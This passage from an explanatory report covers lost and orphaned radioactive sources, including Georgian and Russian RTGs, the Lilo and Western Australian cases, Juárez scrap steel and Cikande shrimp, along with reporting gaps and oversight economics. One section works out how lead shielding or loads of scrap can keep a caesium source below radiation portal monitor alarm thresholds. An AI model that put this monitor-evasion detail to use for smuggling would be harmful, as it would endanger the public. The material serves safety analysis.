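The IAEA thought the team could have waited until spring if someone had marked the area and warned local people, because the cores were far from any houses and the ceramic was not going to spread. The Georgian government went ahead in winter because the public was frightened. The injuries at Lia were severe, but the accident did not spread contamination as the one in Goiânia had, largely because the cores were ceramic.

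Two of Georgia's eight cores were still missing when the IAEA published its report in 2014.

### The jacket at Lilo

The Soviet Union also left radioactive sources at the Lilo training centre, 25 km east of Tbilisi, which had a perimeter fence and soldiers living inside it. Soviet troops had used the centre for civil defence exercises, apparently including practice with radiation detectors, and the Georgian Army took it over in 1992. According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Lilo* (2000), the Georgian Army received no list of the radioactive sources on the site.

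Between April and August 1997, soldiers at the centre developed sores that army doctors mistook for heat burns, allergies or inflamed blood vessels. One had complained of symptoms as early as June 1996. Georgian doctors first diagnosed radiation burns in June 1997, but the army did not find a radioactive hot spot at the centre until 26 August. On 13 September, searchers removed a metal cylinder 6 mm across and 12 mm long from the pocket of a soldier's winter jacket.

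The source contained 0.164 TBq of caesium-137, more than one and a half times the D-value. Soldiers at Lilo may have been exposed on and off for 60 to 300 days.

Nobody could tell the searchers what they were looking for, so they identified the caesium by measuring how much of its radiation a sheet of lead absorbed. They surveyed 250,000 square metres and found 12 caesium sources, a weak cobalt source and about 200 old gunsights containing radium. One caesium source of 0.126 TBq lay 30 cm under the football pitch, and a much weaker one was buried near the smoking area. Two more were in a refuse heap outside the fence, near what were probably their lead containers. The sources in the jacket and under the pitch were by far the strongest the searchers measured out in the open.

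Eleven people were injured, and several needed repeated plastic surgery. The IAEA lists the missing inventory, the lack of regulatory control and the lack of clear warning labels among the contributing causes. It recommended that the regulator oversee military sources and that no source be transferred to a new owner without the regulator's approval. The army at Lilo was guarding the sources without knowing they existed. Handing over an inventory in 1992 would have taken almost no effort and would have given the army a reason to look for them.

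### Getting the generators back

In 1995 Norway, which borders Russia's Murmansk region, began paying to remove RTGs. Nilsen (1997) reported that a lighthouse on the Kola peninsula was about to switch from strontium to solar power with money from a Norwegian county. By the end of 2004 the Norwegian programme had removed 60 RTGs and installed 36 solar replacements.

A helicopter or boat took each generator to a depot near Murmansk, and from there it went by land to the Moscow region. VNIITFA extracted the core in a shielded chamber, and the core then went to Mayak, a nuclear complex in the Urals, for storage. Standring and colleagues were worried about the number of civilian and military organisations involved, because a source could be lost at each handover. They also considered leaving the generators in place, with fences, warning signs and regular maintenance, but concluded that removal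 should continue. For generators still awaiting removal, they suggested welding the casings shut.

Other countries helped remove the generators. The United States signed an agreement with Russia in 2003 to remove the transport ministry's RTGs along the Northern Sea Route, the shipping lane north of Siberia, and later extended the work to naval RTGs in the Far East. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, approved a master plan in 2007. According to *Successful Recovery and Decommissioning of Russian RTGs* (Grigoriev and Porter, 2016), the plan set out how to collect the generators and whether to store them first or send them straight for dismantling. It also recommended remote monitoring for those at higher risk, such as units near towns. A 2008 action plan divided up the work so that donors would not duplicate each other's efforts.

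The American programme dealt with 486 RTGs and supplied 295 replacement power sources, according to Bellona (2015). The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced that the last 14 RTGs the programme collected from the Northern Sea Route contained more than a million curies (37,000 TBq) of strontium-90.

Norway helped remove more than 180 RTGs at a cost of €20 million. Removing another 55 from Kaliningrad and the Gulf of Finland cost €6 million. Both projects work out to about €110,000 per RTG. At that rate, removing 1,000 would cost roughly €110 million, about what the National Academies expected the clean-up of a single building in Seattle to cost. The most remote sites probably cost more.

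### How many are still missing?

Grigoriev and Porter, who worked on the programme from the Russian and American sides, put the share of RTGs recovered by 2016 at 98%. A VNIITFA official had put it at only 80% in late 2015. The higher figure fits better with the remaining generators Bellona mentioned, 12 still running on the Kamchatka peninsula and one in Sakhalin that nobody had located, since 13 out of 1,000 is just over 1%. By September 2017, Rosatom was reporting more than 1,000 decommissioned, according to Bellona (2017).

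However, the 98% is best read as a share of the RTGs that somebody knew about, because the total is uncertain. Soviet industry reportedly made around 1,500 RTGs, while Agapov counted 998 in Russia in 2003 and the other former republics had about 30. Many of the rest had presumably been retired by then, but that is hard to check without the factory's records. Steven Porter, who led the American engineering work, said there had been no data on the number or even the location of the 486 generators his programme dealt with.

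Helicopters dropped several of the generators into the sea while transporting them. One fell off Sakhalin in August 1997, in about 20 metres of water, and the navy later retrieved it. In June 2004, Bellona (2004) reported that other generators were at unknown spots in the Sea of Okhotsk and that the navy could not afford the $700,000 for a search. That August the governor of Chukotka, the businessman Roman Abramovich, wrote to President Putin about a lost generator. Putin ordered urgent action, and an emergency fund provided money. Bellona (2004) reported in November that a survey ship had searched 2.7 square kilometres and found the generator 34 metres down, a mile from shore. Evidently the navy had been able to search but had lacked the money to do so.

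Another RTG may still be in the sea off Sakhalin. In 2017 the mayor of Makarov, a coastal town on the island, said divers had found one in 14 metres of water. The navy replied that it had already disposed of every unit belonging to its Pacific Fleet. Bellona was inclined to believe the mayor, since officials had confirmed other radioactive objects in the same waters. It could be the RTG Russia had failed to locate two years earlier, but nobody has established that.

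A generator on the seabed is less dangerous than one in a forest. Standring and colleagues modelled a broken generator with its core fully exposed to seawater and assumed that the ceramic dissolved twice as fast as in experiments. Even then, a teenager would have to eat about 10,000 kg of fish from the contaminated area in a year to reach the public dose limit. They advised monitoring the water rather than searching extensively for any core lost at sea during transport. Their estimate relies on laboratory data about the ceramic, and Cape Navarin is a reason for some caution about applying those data outside the laboratory.

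### Losing a generator without losing a country

Many records are missing because the Soviet Union collapsed, but some problems began earlier. Alimov describes an RTG in Chukotka that may have been damaged in a transport accident in March 1983, which its managers concealed.

The United States lost a plutonium-powered generator in 1965 on a joint mission with India, even though both governments were stable and knew exactly what they had. The CIA and Indian intelligence sent climbers up Nanda Devi, a Himalayan peak, with the generator, which was meant to power a station monitoring Chinese missile tests. Bad weather forced the climbers to leave the equipment on the mountain. When a team returned the following year, the generator was gone, probably carried off by an avalanche, and later searches failed to find it. Because the mission was secret, people living below the mountain had no warning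 for more than a decade. India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, told parliament about the loss in 1978.

The United States kept better control of its generators in Alaska, where it had installed at least ten at remote military listening posts in the 1960s and 1970s. The Air Force did not begin replacing them until a brush fire threatened one in 1992, but it still knew where they were and had the money to install diesel generators instead.

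## How do sources go missing in ordinary industry and trade?

In January 2023, Rio Tinto sent away a damaged gauge whose caesium source ended up beside a highway in Western Australia. Nobody noticed it was missing for almost two weeks, even though a working regulator already knew about the gauge and Rio Tinto, one of the world's largest mining companies, had the money and records that the Goiânia clinic and the Russian lighthouse services lacked.

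### A capsule on the Great Northern Highway

The source was a ceramic capsule, 8 mm by 6 mm, from the Gudai-Darri iron ore mine. Its activity was about 0.02 TBq, a fifth of the D-value, which puts it in Category 4. According to *Missing Source Dose Assessment* (2023), by Australia's federal radiation protection agency, ARPANSA, holding the capsule for one minute would give the most exposed square centimetre of skin a dose of 870 millisievert. That dose could cause ulcers. The agency's figure of 5.14 sievert for an hour in a pocket is probably ten times too low, because an hour at the one-minute rate would give about 52 sievert.

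The gauge had already come apart once, on 12 December 2022, according to *Lost Radioactive Source Capsule January 2023* (Harris, 2023), a talk by Rio Tinto's chief adviser on radiation. The top plate had come off, and the shielding had dropped about two metres with the capsule still inside. Rio Tinto told the authorities and put the parts in a radiation store. On 10 and 11 January, a licensed contractor reassembled the gauge and bolted it into a crate for the 1,400 km journey to Perth. SGS Australia packed the gauge and Centurion transported it, according to BusinessLIVE's *‘Lost’ radiation capsule to be securely stored in Perth amid investigation* (2023).

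Vibration then shook the gauge apart. Twelve small bolts held the casing together, each by only a few turns of thread, and spring washers were the only protection against loosening. One of the two bolts that fixed the gauge to the crate also worked free and wore its hole wider. The capsule presumably fell out through that hole.

*ALARA learnings of the lost radioactive source in the West Australian outback* (Harris, 2025) places the loss about 160 km from the mine and 13 days before anyone reported it, which dates it to 12 January. (ALARA is the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable.) The truck reached Perth on the 15th or 16th, depending on the account, but the contractor did not discover that the capsule was missing until the 25th.

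The firm looking after the gauge was the first to notice that the source was missing, and it could have noticed much sooner. The paperwork for a radioactive package includes a number based on the dose rate one metre away. Harris suggests measuring the dose rate again on arrival whenever a package is damaged or the journey is not routine. With the source gone, the reading would have dropped to almost nothing.

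### Finding it again

The capsule had lost its shielding, which made it dangerous to pick up but fairly easy to detect. ARPANSA calculated a dose rate of 7.3 microsievert per hour at 15 metres. A detector in a moving car gives a lower figure because it averages over the distance the car covers during each reading. In the worst case, one reading ends and the next begins just as the car passes the source. The result is then

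reading = R ÷ (y × L) × arctan(L ÷ y)

where R is the dose rate at one metre, y is the distance in metres between the source and the car's path, and L is the number of metres the car travels during the reading. At 70 km/h, a detector that takes a reading every second would show 5 microsievert per hour for a source 15 metres away. One that takes a reading every three seconds would show 2.4. Natural background is around 0.1, so either would stand out. A bank of soil could weaken the signal badly, however, and ARPANSA advised driving along both sides of the road.

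A search car found the capsule two metres from the edge of the road on 1 February, seven days into the operation, according to DFES's *Radioactive Capsule Found in Pilbara*, an announcement by the state's emergency services department. The capsule was 74 km south of the town of Newman and 8 km from the nearest parking bay. The Radiological Council's *Information for community members regarding safety of missing radiological capsule* (2023), a fact sheet from the state regulator, reports that it was intact and had contaminated nothing. Harris attributes the lack of any significant public dose to "good luck not good practice".

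### A thousand-dollar fine that nobody paid

The Radiological Council investigated and brought no charges. The maximum fine for failing to store or transport radioactive material safely was A$1,000, according to AAP's *No charges or fines for WA's wayward radioactive pill*, plus A$50 for each day an offence continued. The state's health minister had already called the penalty "unacceptably low". Rio Tinto offered to pay for the search, which must have cost far more than the maximum fine.

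Harris, who works for Rio Tinto, mostly blames the gauge's design and the contractor's packing. The physical evidence supports him on the design. Rio Tinto had five of these gauges, all less than a year old by his account, and another was two loose bolts away from failing in the same way. But the transport rules already required nuts and bolts that cannot work loose, even after repeated use, according to a clause quoted in ARPS's *Missing Radioactive Source Incident in WA* (2023), a set of slides from a radiation protection conference.

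The mine's gauge also did not match its approval. The regulator had approved a new model with lead shielding, but the gauge had tungsten shielding and a label for the old model. Harris was not sure that anyone had tested the tungsten version for vibration. Everyone in the chain had a licence or an approval, but none of those documents showed whether the bolts would hold.

The regulator ordered checks on similar gauges across the state, but the longer-term response was slow. The regulator withheld the details of its investigation on security grounds. In August 2024 the Radiation Health and Safety Advisory Council, a federal body, complained in *Residual Risks and Loss of Sealed Radioactive Sources in Australia* that there was still no public analysis of the root causes. According to the Radiological Council's annual report for 2024, Parliament did not amend the state's radiation safety act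 that year, and regulators were still discussing new equipment standards.

### A cylinder missing from a Thai power plant

A source can also disappear from the site where it is installed. A power plant in Prachin Buri, a province east of Bangkok, used a caesium gauge on one of its silos. The source sat in a metal cylinder about 30 cm long that weighed 25 kg, most of it shielding. On 10 March 2023 the operator reported the cylinder missing, and officials suspected it had been gone since February.

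Here too, the owner was the first to notice the loss, but nobody could say exactly when the cylinder had gone missing. A gauge like this can work for decades with little attention, so staff have few reasons to look at it. A thief or a scrap dealer would see it as 25 kg of metal.

Searchers took detectors around the province's scrapyards and foundries. Within ten days they found caesium-137 in furnace dust caught by filters at a foundry in Kabin Buri, a neighbouring district. Melting destroys serial numbers, so nobody could prove that the caesium came from the missing cylinder. It probably did, though, because another caesium source is very unlikely to have gone into a furnace nearby at about the same time.

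The Thai source was weak, with an activity of about 0.0015 TBq, just enough for Category 4 and less than a tenth of the Australian capsule's. Tests on the foundry's workers found no contamination. But once the caesium was in the furnace, the authorities had to deal with tonnes of dust instead of one cylinder.

### What a furnace does to a source

Caesium ends up in the furnace dust because it boils at about 670°C, far below the melting point of steel. It leaves the furnace as vapour and condenses on particles in the smoke. If the filters work, they collect most of it, and the steel stays fairly clean. Cobalt dissolves in the molten steel, so it ends up in the products the foundry ships to customers.

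In 1977 a private hospital in Ciudad Juárez, on Mexico's border with Texas, bought a second-hand American teletherapy unit and imported it without the regulator's authorisation. The hospital had nobody qualified to run the machine and kept it in a warehouse for six years. Because the regulator had not authorised it, the source was an orphan from the day it crossed the border, even though it had an owner and was kept in a locked room.

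On 6 December 1983 a hospital maintenance worker took the unit apart, loaded the heavy parts into a pickup truck and sold them to a scrapyard. He had broken open the capsule, which held about 6,000 cobalt pellets, each roughly a millimetre across. Some pellets fell out in the truck, and others spread through the yard, where the magnets that moved scrap picked them up with the steel. Foundries then melted the scrap into reinforcing bars for concrete and bases for restaurant tables.

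On 16 January 1984, a lorry carrying some of the reinforcing bars took a wrong turn near Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, and set off a radiation detector. Forty-one days had passed since the theft, and neither the hospital nor the regulator had raised the alarm. Builders were already using the steel. Mexican inspectors later checked more than 17,000 buildings, and the authorities had 814 of them partly or completely demolished.

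That was more than a hundred times the number of houses demolished in Goiânia, even though the source was solid metal. Normal steel deliveries had spread the cobalt.

### Shrimp from Cikande

Four decades later, another alarm abroad led to the discovery of a melted source in Indonesia. On 19 August 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that border officers had detected caesium-137 in shipping containers at four American ports. The containers came from a company that processed frozen shrimp in Cikande, an industrial district west of Jakarta. One sample of breaded shrimp contained about 68 becquerels per kilogram, far below the FDA's action level of 1,200. The agency still advised the public not to eat the affected shrimp, because small doses can add up over time.

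Indonesian investigators traced the caesium to a nearby smelter that made stainless steel from scrap. They found contamination at 22 production facilities in the district, and nine people needed treatment for internal contamination. Officials suspected that the smelter had melted a caesium source hidden among its scrap. The original owner of such a source might be in Indonesia or in any country that exports scrap, and the melting destroyed most of the evidence.

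Nobody near the smelter had raised an alarm before the containers reached the United States. The shrimp company had no reason to test its food for caesium, since it used no radioactive material and had presumably never heard of the source. Searchers in Prachin Buri knew what to look for and roughly where because the owner had reported the loss, though late, while investigators in Cikande had to trace the contamination back from the shrimp.

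### How monitors detect a source, and how they miss one

Scrapyards, steelworks and border crossings use similar radiation detectors. A lorry drives slowly between two pillars containing large sheets of plastic that give off a tiny flash when a gamma ray hits them. Light sensors count the flashes, and the system compares the total with the natural background.

The background fluctuates, so the alarm needs a margin. If the monitor normally counts B flashes in a given time, chance makes the number vary by about √B. An operator might set the alarm at

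B + 4√B

With a background of 1,000 flashes, the alarm would go off at about 1,126, or 13% above normal. A lower setting would catch weaker sources but also trigger more alarms from harmless causes, such as ceramics, fertiliser and people who have recently had medical scans. After an alarm, staff identify the material with a handheld instrument that measures the energy of its gamma rays.

Scrap makes a source harder to detect because it shields the radiation. For the Australian search, ARPANSA calculated that 50 centimetres of concrete would have cut the reading from the lost capsule from 7.3 to 0.013 microsievert per hour, a factor of about 560. Shielding against caesium's gamma rays depends mainly on the mass in the way, so 1.25 metres of loose scrap with a density of one tonne per cubic metre, about half the width of a lorry, should have about the same effect.

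Suppose the bare Australian capsule lay in the middle of a load of scrap, 2.5 metres from a detector. The scrap would reduce the dose rate at the detector from about 260 microsieverts per hour to about 0.5, still several times the background, so the alarm should sound. The weaker Thai source would add about 0.035, roughly a third of the background, which a good monitor should also detect.

If the source is still in its shield, however, five centimetres of lead would cut the radiation by a further factor of more than 100. Even the Australian capsule would then add less than 0.005 microsievert per hour, or 5% of the background, and the lorry would probably pass. The load also blocks some of the natural radiation coming up from the ground, so the count tends to dip as a lorry drives through, and the dip can hide a faint source.

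An intact shield protects the people handling a source but also hides it from the radiation monitor at the gate. The source becomes dangerous when a shredder or furnace destroys the shield. Steelworks can reduce the risk by putting a second detector on the crane that unloads the scrap, where less metal blocks the radiation, and by testing the molten steel and furnace dust. The dust tests come too late to prevent contamination of the furnace, but they can stop contaminated material from leaving the site.

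Port monitors can miss a complete source inside a lead pot, but they are much better at detecting material that has escaped its shield. A container holding 20 tonnes of shrimp as contaminated as the FDA's sample would have a total activity of only 1.4 million becquerels, about 1/70,000 of the D-value, and monitors can detect contamination on roughly this scale.

### What the IAEA's database counts

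The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database listed 4,626 incidents by the end of 2025. Of these, 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Almost 55% of the thefts happened during authorised transport. Physics Today puts the share at nearly 70% for the past decade.

News accounts differ on how much of the stolen material is still missing. The IAEA's press release, reprinted in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Database* (2026), gives an unrecovered rate of more than 59% for transport thefts and adds "about 400 incidents", which could mean either all the transport thefts or only the unrecovered ones. It must mean all of them, because about 400 of the 730 thefts (55%) occurred during transport. At 59%, the material from roughly 240 of those is still missing. If 400 were the unrecovered number,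 there would have to be about 680 transport thefts, or 93% of all thefts.

Reported thefts in transport are rare relative to the number of shipments, so their large share of all thefts does not prove that a journey is especially risky. Nuclear News quotes an IAEA estimate of 20 million shipments of radioactive material a year. Four hundred thefts over 33 years is about 12 a year, or one reported theft for about every 1.6 million shipments at that rate. Many thieves probably want the vehicle, or mistake the device for something they can sell. The database can't confirm this because the motive is undetermined for 86.6% of thefts (Pashby, 2026, *8 instances of radioactive material incidents in the UK since 2015*).

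### What voluntary reports leave out

States decide for themselves what to report, and most report nothing in a given year. In 2025, 34 of the 145 participating states reported incidents, compared with 32 in 2024 (IAEA, 2025) and 31 in 2023 (BusinessLIVE, *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows*, 2024). The published totals don't show whether a state that sent no reports lost nothing, failed to notice its losses, or chose to keep quiet about them.

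Yearly changes in reported incidents are hard to interpret. Reports rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to states reporting older cases. Better detection can also raise the count. When reports of contaminated manufactured goods increased in 2024, the IAEA's director of nuclear security, Elena Buglova, took this as a sign that some countries were failing to prevent unauthorised disposal and that the detection system was working.

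Some incidents never reach the government that would pass them on. Western Australia's regulator acknowledges in its 2024 report that there is "no certainty that all incidents are reported" to it. The federal advisory council found that Australia's national incident register often received reports a year or more late and that regulators rarely updated them afterwards. Australia has well-staffed regulators and a free press, so these gaps are probably wider in many other countries.

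Outsiders cannot check much of this because the IAEA restricts access to the individual records. Pashby, a British journalist, had to ask the UK Home Office for the country's submissions and received a list of eight incidents since 2015. One was the poisoning of the Russian defector Alexander Litvinenko with polonium-210. He died in 2006, but the Home Office listed the case under 2016, when a public inquiry published its report. Another, also counted as one incident, was a loss of fluorine-18, a medical material with a half-life of under two hours, which someone found in a London street in 2021.

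The same problem applies to a theft in Brazil in the autumn of 2026. The Russian state broadcaster RT reported in *Roban en Brasil una furgoneta con material radiactivo de uso médico* (2026) that thieves took a van carrying actinium-225, which a supplier had shipped from the United States to treat a man with prostate cancer. Actinium-225 has a half-life of about ten days, so little more than 1% would have been left by early December. A stolen caesium source would have lost less than half a per cent of its activity in the same two months, but the database would count each as one theft.

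## Why does oversight weaken as devices spread and age?

A small clinic, several Soviet ministries and one of the world's largest mining companies all lost control of radioactive sources, so neither poverty nor bad government explains every case. The cases differ most in how long the loss went unnoticed and in who noticed it. The table below starts the clock when custody first failed, which was often years before anyone got hurt. (Custody is a named party's duty to keep a device safe, together with the practical means to do so.)

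| Case | First broken link | Time until discovery | Discoverer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciudad Juárez, 1977 | Hospital imported the machine without authorisation | More than 6 years | Radiation detector at a US laboratory |
| Goiânia, 1985 | Clinic moved without telling the regulator | 21 months | A scrap dealer's wife, then a visiting physicist |
| Lilo, 1992 | Soviet troops left no list of sources | 5 years | Doctors treating soldiers' burns |
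| Lia, 1990s | Nobody looked after the generators | Probably 3 years or more | Hospital doctors |
| Western Australia, 2023 | Bolts shook loose on a lorry | 13 days | The contractor looking after the gauge |
| Prachin Buri, 2023 | Cylinder vanished from a power plant | Probably weeks | The plant's operator |
| Cikande, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | US border officers |

In Australia and Thailand, the source belonged to a working business, and the people responsible for it noticed the loss within weeks. In Juárez, Goiânia, Lilo and Lia, nobody was checking on the source any more. Outsiders discovered those losses after at least 21 months, three of them because people had fallen ill.

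An obvious loss led to a much faster recovery in December 2013, when hijackers near Mexico City stole a lorry taking a 70 TBq cobalt source from a hospital to a waste store. They wanted the lorry and didn't know what was in it. According to the National Academies, police found the source two days later, out of its shielding but intact.

### When a source stops paying its way

While a source is in use, its owner has business reasons to keep track of it and stay in touch with the supplier. Radiographers replace their iridium every three or four months, and the supplier of the new source usually takes back the old one at no charge. Iridium accounts for about 97% of American transactions in Category 1 and 2 sources. Caesium's long half-life makes it convenient, but it also means the owner has no regular contact with a supplier. A caesium source can outlast the machine that holds it and may never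 be exchanged.

An owner who is closing down buys no replacement and has to pay for removal. In the United States, removing a strong source has cost $100,000 to $175,000, according to the National Academies. In *Financial Assurance Requirements for Disposition of Category 1–3 Byproduct Material* (2025), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cites a newer estimate of $200,000 to $220,000 for disposing of a Category 2 quantity of caesium. Some owners did not know about these costs when they acquired the source. Whoever holds the source last must pay the whole bill, even if earlier owners got most of the use from it.

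Delaying removal often appears to save the owner money. Suppose removal costs $150,000 and the owner can earn 5% a year on that money, or $7,500. If a year's storage costs less than that and the price of removal stays the same, the owner saves by waiting, and the same calculation applies the following year. An owner who goes bankrupt before then may never pay for removal, and the NRC notes that federal or state authorities may then have to.

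American rules do little to change this calculation. GAO's *High-Risk Radioactive Material* (2023), an audit for Congress, found that the NRC does not make licensees dispose of an individual source they have stopped using until work ends at a whole building or site. Licensees with sealed caesium have to set money aside for decommissioning only above 3,700 TBq, 50 times the activity of the Goiânia source when new. In May 2026 the NRC proposed raising its thresholds for setting money aside, according to *Material Changes* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

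Government programmes that collect unwanted sources reduce the danger, but the NRC acknowledges that they also give owners a reason to wait for subsidised collection.

Some owners have nowhere to send a source even if they are willing to pay. Oil companies lower americium-241 sources into wells to study the rock. These sources have a working life of about 15 years and a half-life of 432 years. American suppliers ran out of domestic americium in 2003, and the imported material has no permanent disposal route in the United States. GAO cites a government estimate of up to 1,000 imported Category 3 sources, hundreds of which have probably reached the end of their working lives.

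Many owners of these sources are in a boom-and-bust industry. Officials from a working group on disused sources told GAO that a failing company is unlikely to store its sources securely for long. This is a prediction, not a count of companies that abandoned sources, and GAO warns that its interviews cannot be generalised. The prediction is consistent, though, with the money troubles that the Goiânia clinic's owners described.

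### What the regulator never hears about

Regulators learn about most sources from their owners and tend to ask for less information about weaker, more numerous ones. The NRC had about 84,000 Category 1 and 2 sources on its register in May 2024, but it has no central record of the weaker Category 3 sources. A voluntary survey before 2008 found about 5,200 Category 3 sources, and the National Academies think there are now probably more than 10,000.

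Around 2008, the NRC estimated that tracking Category 3 sources would nearly double the number of licensees reporting to the register. In 2009 its commissioners could not agree on whether to expand the register, and in 2021 they decided against including Category 3, after their staff argued that the security risk did not justify the cost. The staff may be right about terrorism, but a regulator can also use a register to notice when an owner has stopped reporting.

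Dividing inspection between several bodies caused trouble in Brazil and Russia, but it doesn't have to. In the United States, 39 states regulate about 80% of radioactive material licences, and all licensees report their strongest sources to the same national register. The number of agencies probably matters less than whether they pass on information, which Brazil's federal and state authorities failed to do.

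Records and staff also disappear without any bankruptcy or change of government. In *An Indian Perspective*, a former head of India's radioisotope programme describes how research interests change and scientists move elsewhere, leaving equipment behind. His example is the cobalt irradiator that Delhi University auctioned as scrap. Some sources are older than the regulator that is supposed to know about them. He adds that every newly found orphan source casts doubt on the whole inventory.

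Indonesia's database of radioactive sources covers only material from 2010 onwards, according to an Indonesian presentation published by Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 2025). A caesium source installed in 2009 would fall outside those records but would still have had about 70% of its activity in 2025.

Investigators first considered whether the Cikande contamination came from imported scrap, according to Jakarta Globe's *Indonesia Probes Possible Crime Behind Radioactive Contamination in Banten*. In December 2025, however, the government's task force said the smelter had bought the contaminated scrap from domestic suppliers, as Pratiwi (2025) reported for Tempo. That makes the gap in the domestic records more important, though nobody has shown that the source was older than the database.

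### Why finders take sources apart

Once no one is looking after a source, its safety depends on whoever finds it. A radiation sign helps only if it is still there and the finder understands it. The scrap workers who dismantled the Delhi irradiator in 2010 did not know it was dangerous. Seven people received doses of 0.6 to 6.8 gray, and one of them died.

People who find a device can see its metal but not its radiation. According to Nuclear News, the IAEA thinks devices attract thieves because they seem to have a high resale or scrap value. Thieves stripped Russia's lighthouse generators for their metal. Designers therefore face an awkward trade-off, because a heavier shield protects the people using a device but also gives thieves more metal to sell.

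Abandoned sources therefore often end up in scrap metal. American scrap dealers and processors report hundreds of radiation alarms a year, according to the National Academies. If a source gets past the detectors and into a furnace, the clean-up typically costs $10 million to $12 million, many times what the last owner would have paid for proper removal.

### A worked example with invented numbers

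A simple model, with rates invented for illustration, shows how much the delay in collecting a disused device could matter. Each of 1,000 devices has a 0.5% chance per year of becoming an orphan while in use. After 15 years the devices go out of use, and the chance rises to 5% per year until someone collects them.

A device stays under control only if it gets through every year without being lost, so the yearly chances of survival multiply. With N devices, s years of service at a yearly risk p, and d years of waiting at a yearly risk q, the expected number of orphans is

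orphans = N × [1 − (1 − p)^s × (1 − q)^d]

By the end of service, this gives 1,000 × (1 − 0.995^15), or about 72. The total then depends on how long collection takes and on whether the risk really does rise:

| Years until collection | Orphans if the risk rises to 5% | Orphans if it stays at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 72 |
| 1 | 119 | 77 |
| 5 | 282 | 95 |
| 10 | 445 | 118 |

If the risk rises, collecting devices promptly prevents far more orphans than controlling them better during service. Halving the risk during service would reduce the ten-year total of orphans only from 445 to 423, while collecting the devices after five years would reduce it to 282. If the risk doesn't rise, a long wait still adds orphans, but far fewer.

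American officials disagree about whether disused sources pose a greater security risk than those in use. NRC officials told GAO that storing disused sources was not a safety or security concern, because the same rules apply whether or not a source is in use. Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs a recovery programme, said disused sources were at greater risk of theft.

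The NRC wrote in 2014 that sources become more likely to be abandoned the longer they remain disused. This would be true whether the yearly risk rises or stays constant, because the total chance of loss grows with time in both cases. The American register can't be used to tell which is happening, because it doesn't show which sources are disused.

The model also ignores recoveries and assumes that the risk is constant within each period and that losing one device does not affect the others. Real losses often come in groups, because a bankruptcy or a collapsing state can affect every device an owner has. Georgia, for example, lost control of all eight of its generators.

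Suppose the 1,000 devices belonged to ten companies with 100 each, and each company either kept all of its devices or lost them all. The average after ten years could still be 445, but the actual number would typically differ from it by about 160, compared with about 16 if the losses were independent. Heavy losses would be concentrated in a few years, so most years would look reassuring.

### Does the rarity of accidents show that oversight works?

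The IAEA's director general argued in the foreword to the agency's Goiânia report that accidents were rare given the number of sources in use, and that this showed the rules were effective. The NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* makes a similar argument, describing a "low possibility of harm" to workers and the public.

American figures support this view. The National Academies report that about 249 of the country's roughly 2 million sealed sources were lost, abandoned or stolen in 2017. That is about one in 8,000, or a fortieth of the hypothetical risk during service. At that rate, 1,000 devices would produce about two losses in 15 years. Owners or authorities recovered two-thirds of the sources lost in 2017.

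The record was even better for the strongest sources. None of the 249 was in Category 1, and only one of the eight in Categories 2 and 3 remained missing. A 2018 review found that thieves had taken six Category 2 sources and no Category 1 sources since the NRC's stricter security rules took effect in 2013.

The IAEA's worldwide figures are harder to interpret. According to Physics Today, reported incidents have fluctuated around 180 a year since 2007. The number of strong sources on the American register grew by about a third between 2009 and 2021. If detection and reporting improved over the same period, as the IAEA believes, actual losses may have fallen.

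When an idle source goes missing, people seem to take longer to notice. The evidence that idle sources go missing more often is weaker, since most of the devices that American licensees report missing are mobile or portable, and many were probably still in use. But these reports may undercount idle sources, because a radiographer who finds an empty van will report it the same day, while an idle source can disappear from a storeroom without anyone reporting it.

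Accidents with orphan sources are also unusually deadly. *Reported Radiation Overexposure Accidents Worldwide, 1980-2013* (Coeytaux, Bey and colleagues, 2015) lists 634 accidents in which people received harmful doses. Orphan sources caused 5% of the accidents (32) but 19% of the deaths (37 of 190). That is about 1.2 deaths per accident, compared with 0.25 for the others.

However, industrial and orphan-source accidents together fell from 60% of the reports in the 1980s to 17% in the 2000s. Part of that drop came from a rise in reported medical accidents, but the numbers of industrial and orphan-source accidents also fell.

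Coeytaux and colleagues name underreporting as their main limitation, and their figures allow a rough estimate of its size. One American registry had 194 records that met their criteria, and 70 of these appeared in none of their other material, which therefore covered about 64% of the registry's cases. If each record was a separate accident and the other material covered the same share of all accidents, the 564 accidents in that material would imply a true total of about 880 (564 ÷ 0.64). Even that is probably too low, because well-known accidents tend to appear in every collection.

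The review also counts only people with high doses, so it would leave out the caesium release in Seattle, which was very costly to clean up but gave nobody a high dose. Low casualty figures are good evidence that oversight prevents deaths, but weaker evidence that it keeps track of sources.

### What the famous accidents leave out

The best-known cases are a biased sample. In 1988 the IAEA said it intended to review every serious radiological accident and publish a detailed account, so its case studies start from accidents. If an owner notices that a source is missing and finds it the same afternoon, the loss is unlikely to get its own report. The comparison of cases therefore probably understates how often owners notice a loss quickly.

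Many sources in famous accidents were disused, but the danger of disuse also depends on how many disused sources never cause an accident, and that number is large. Between 1997 and January 2021, one American programme collected 41,070 unwanted sources, according to the National Academies, and presumably most of them still had a keeper. In 2018 the IAEA helped remove 27 strong sources from five South American countries. Some had been in hospital storage for more than 40 years. If the risk of losing control of a source were 5% a year, it would have only about a 13% chance of staying under control for that long. The real risk may therefore be lower, though nobody can count the sources that disappeared in the meantime.

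Accident investigations can also mislead about causes. Investigators list every missing sign, late inspection and incomplete record, but the same faults probably exist at many sites where nothing has gone wrong. Only a comparison with those sites would show which faults matter most.

Case studies also undercount failures, because they leave out sources that nobody finds and injuries that doctors mistake for insect bites. Most incidents in a public database kept by the James Martin Center, an American research institute, come from North America. The National Academies attribute this to more open reporting there rather than worse control of sources.

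Routine inspections avoid some of these problems because they do not start from an accident. The low number of mismatches in Canada's 2024 checks suggests that control there is good. But these checks can only show that a registered source is missing, so they would not have detected the unauthorised Juárez machine, which would not have been on the register.

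## What rules followed the accidents, and how well do they work?

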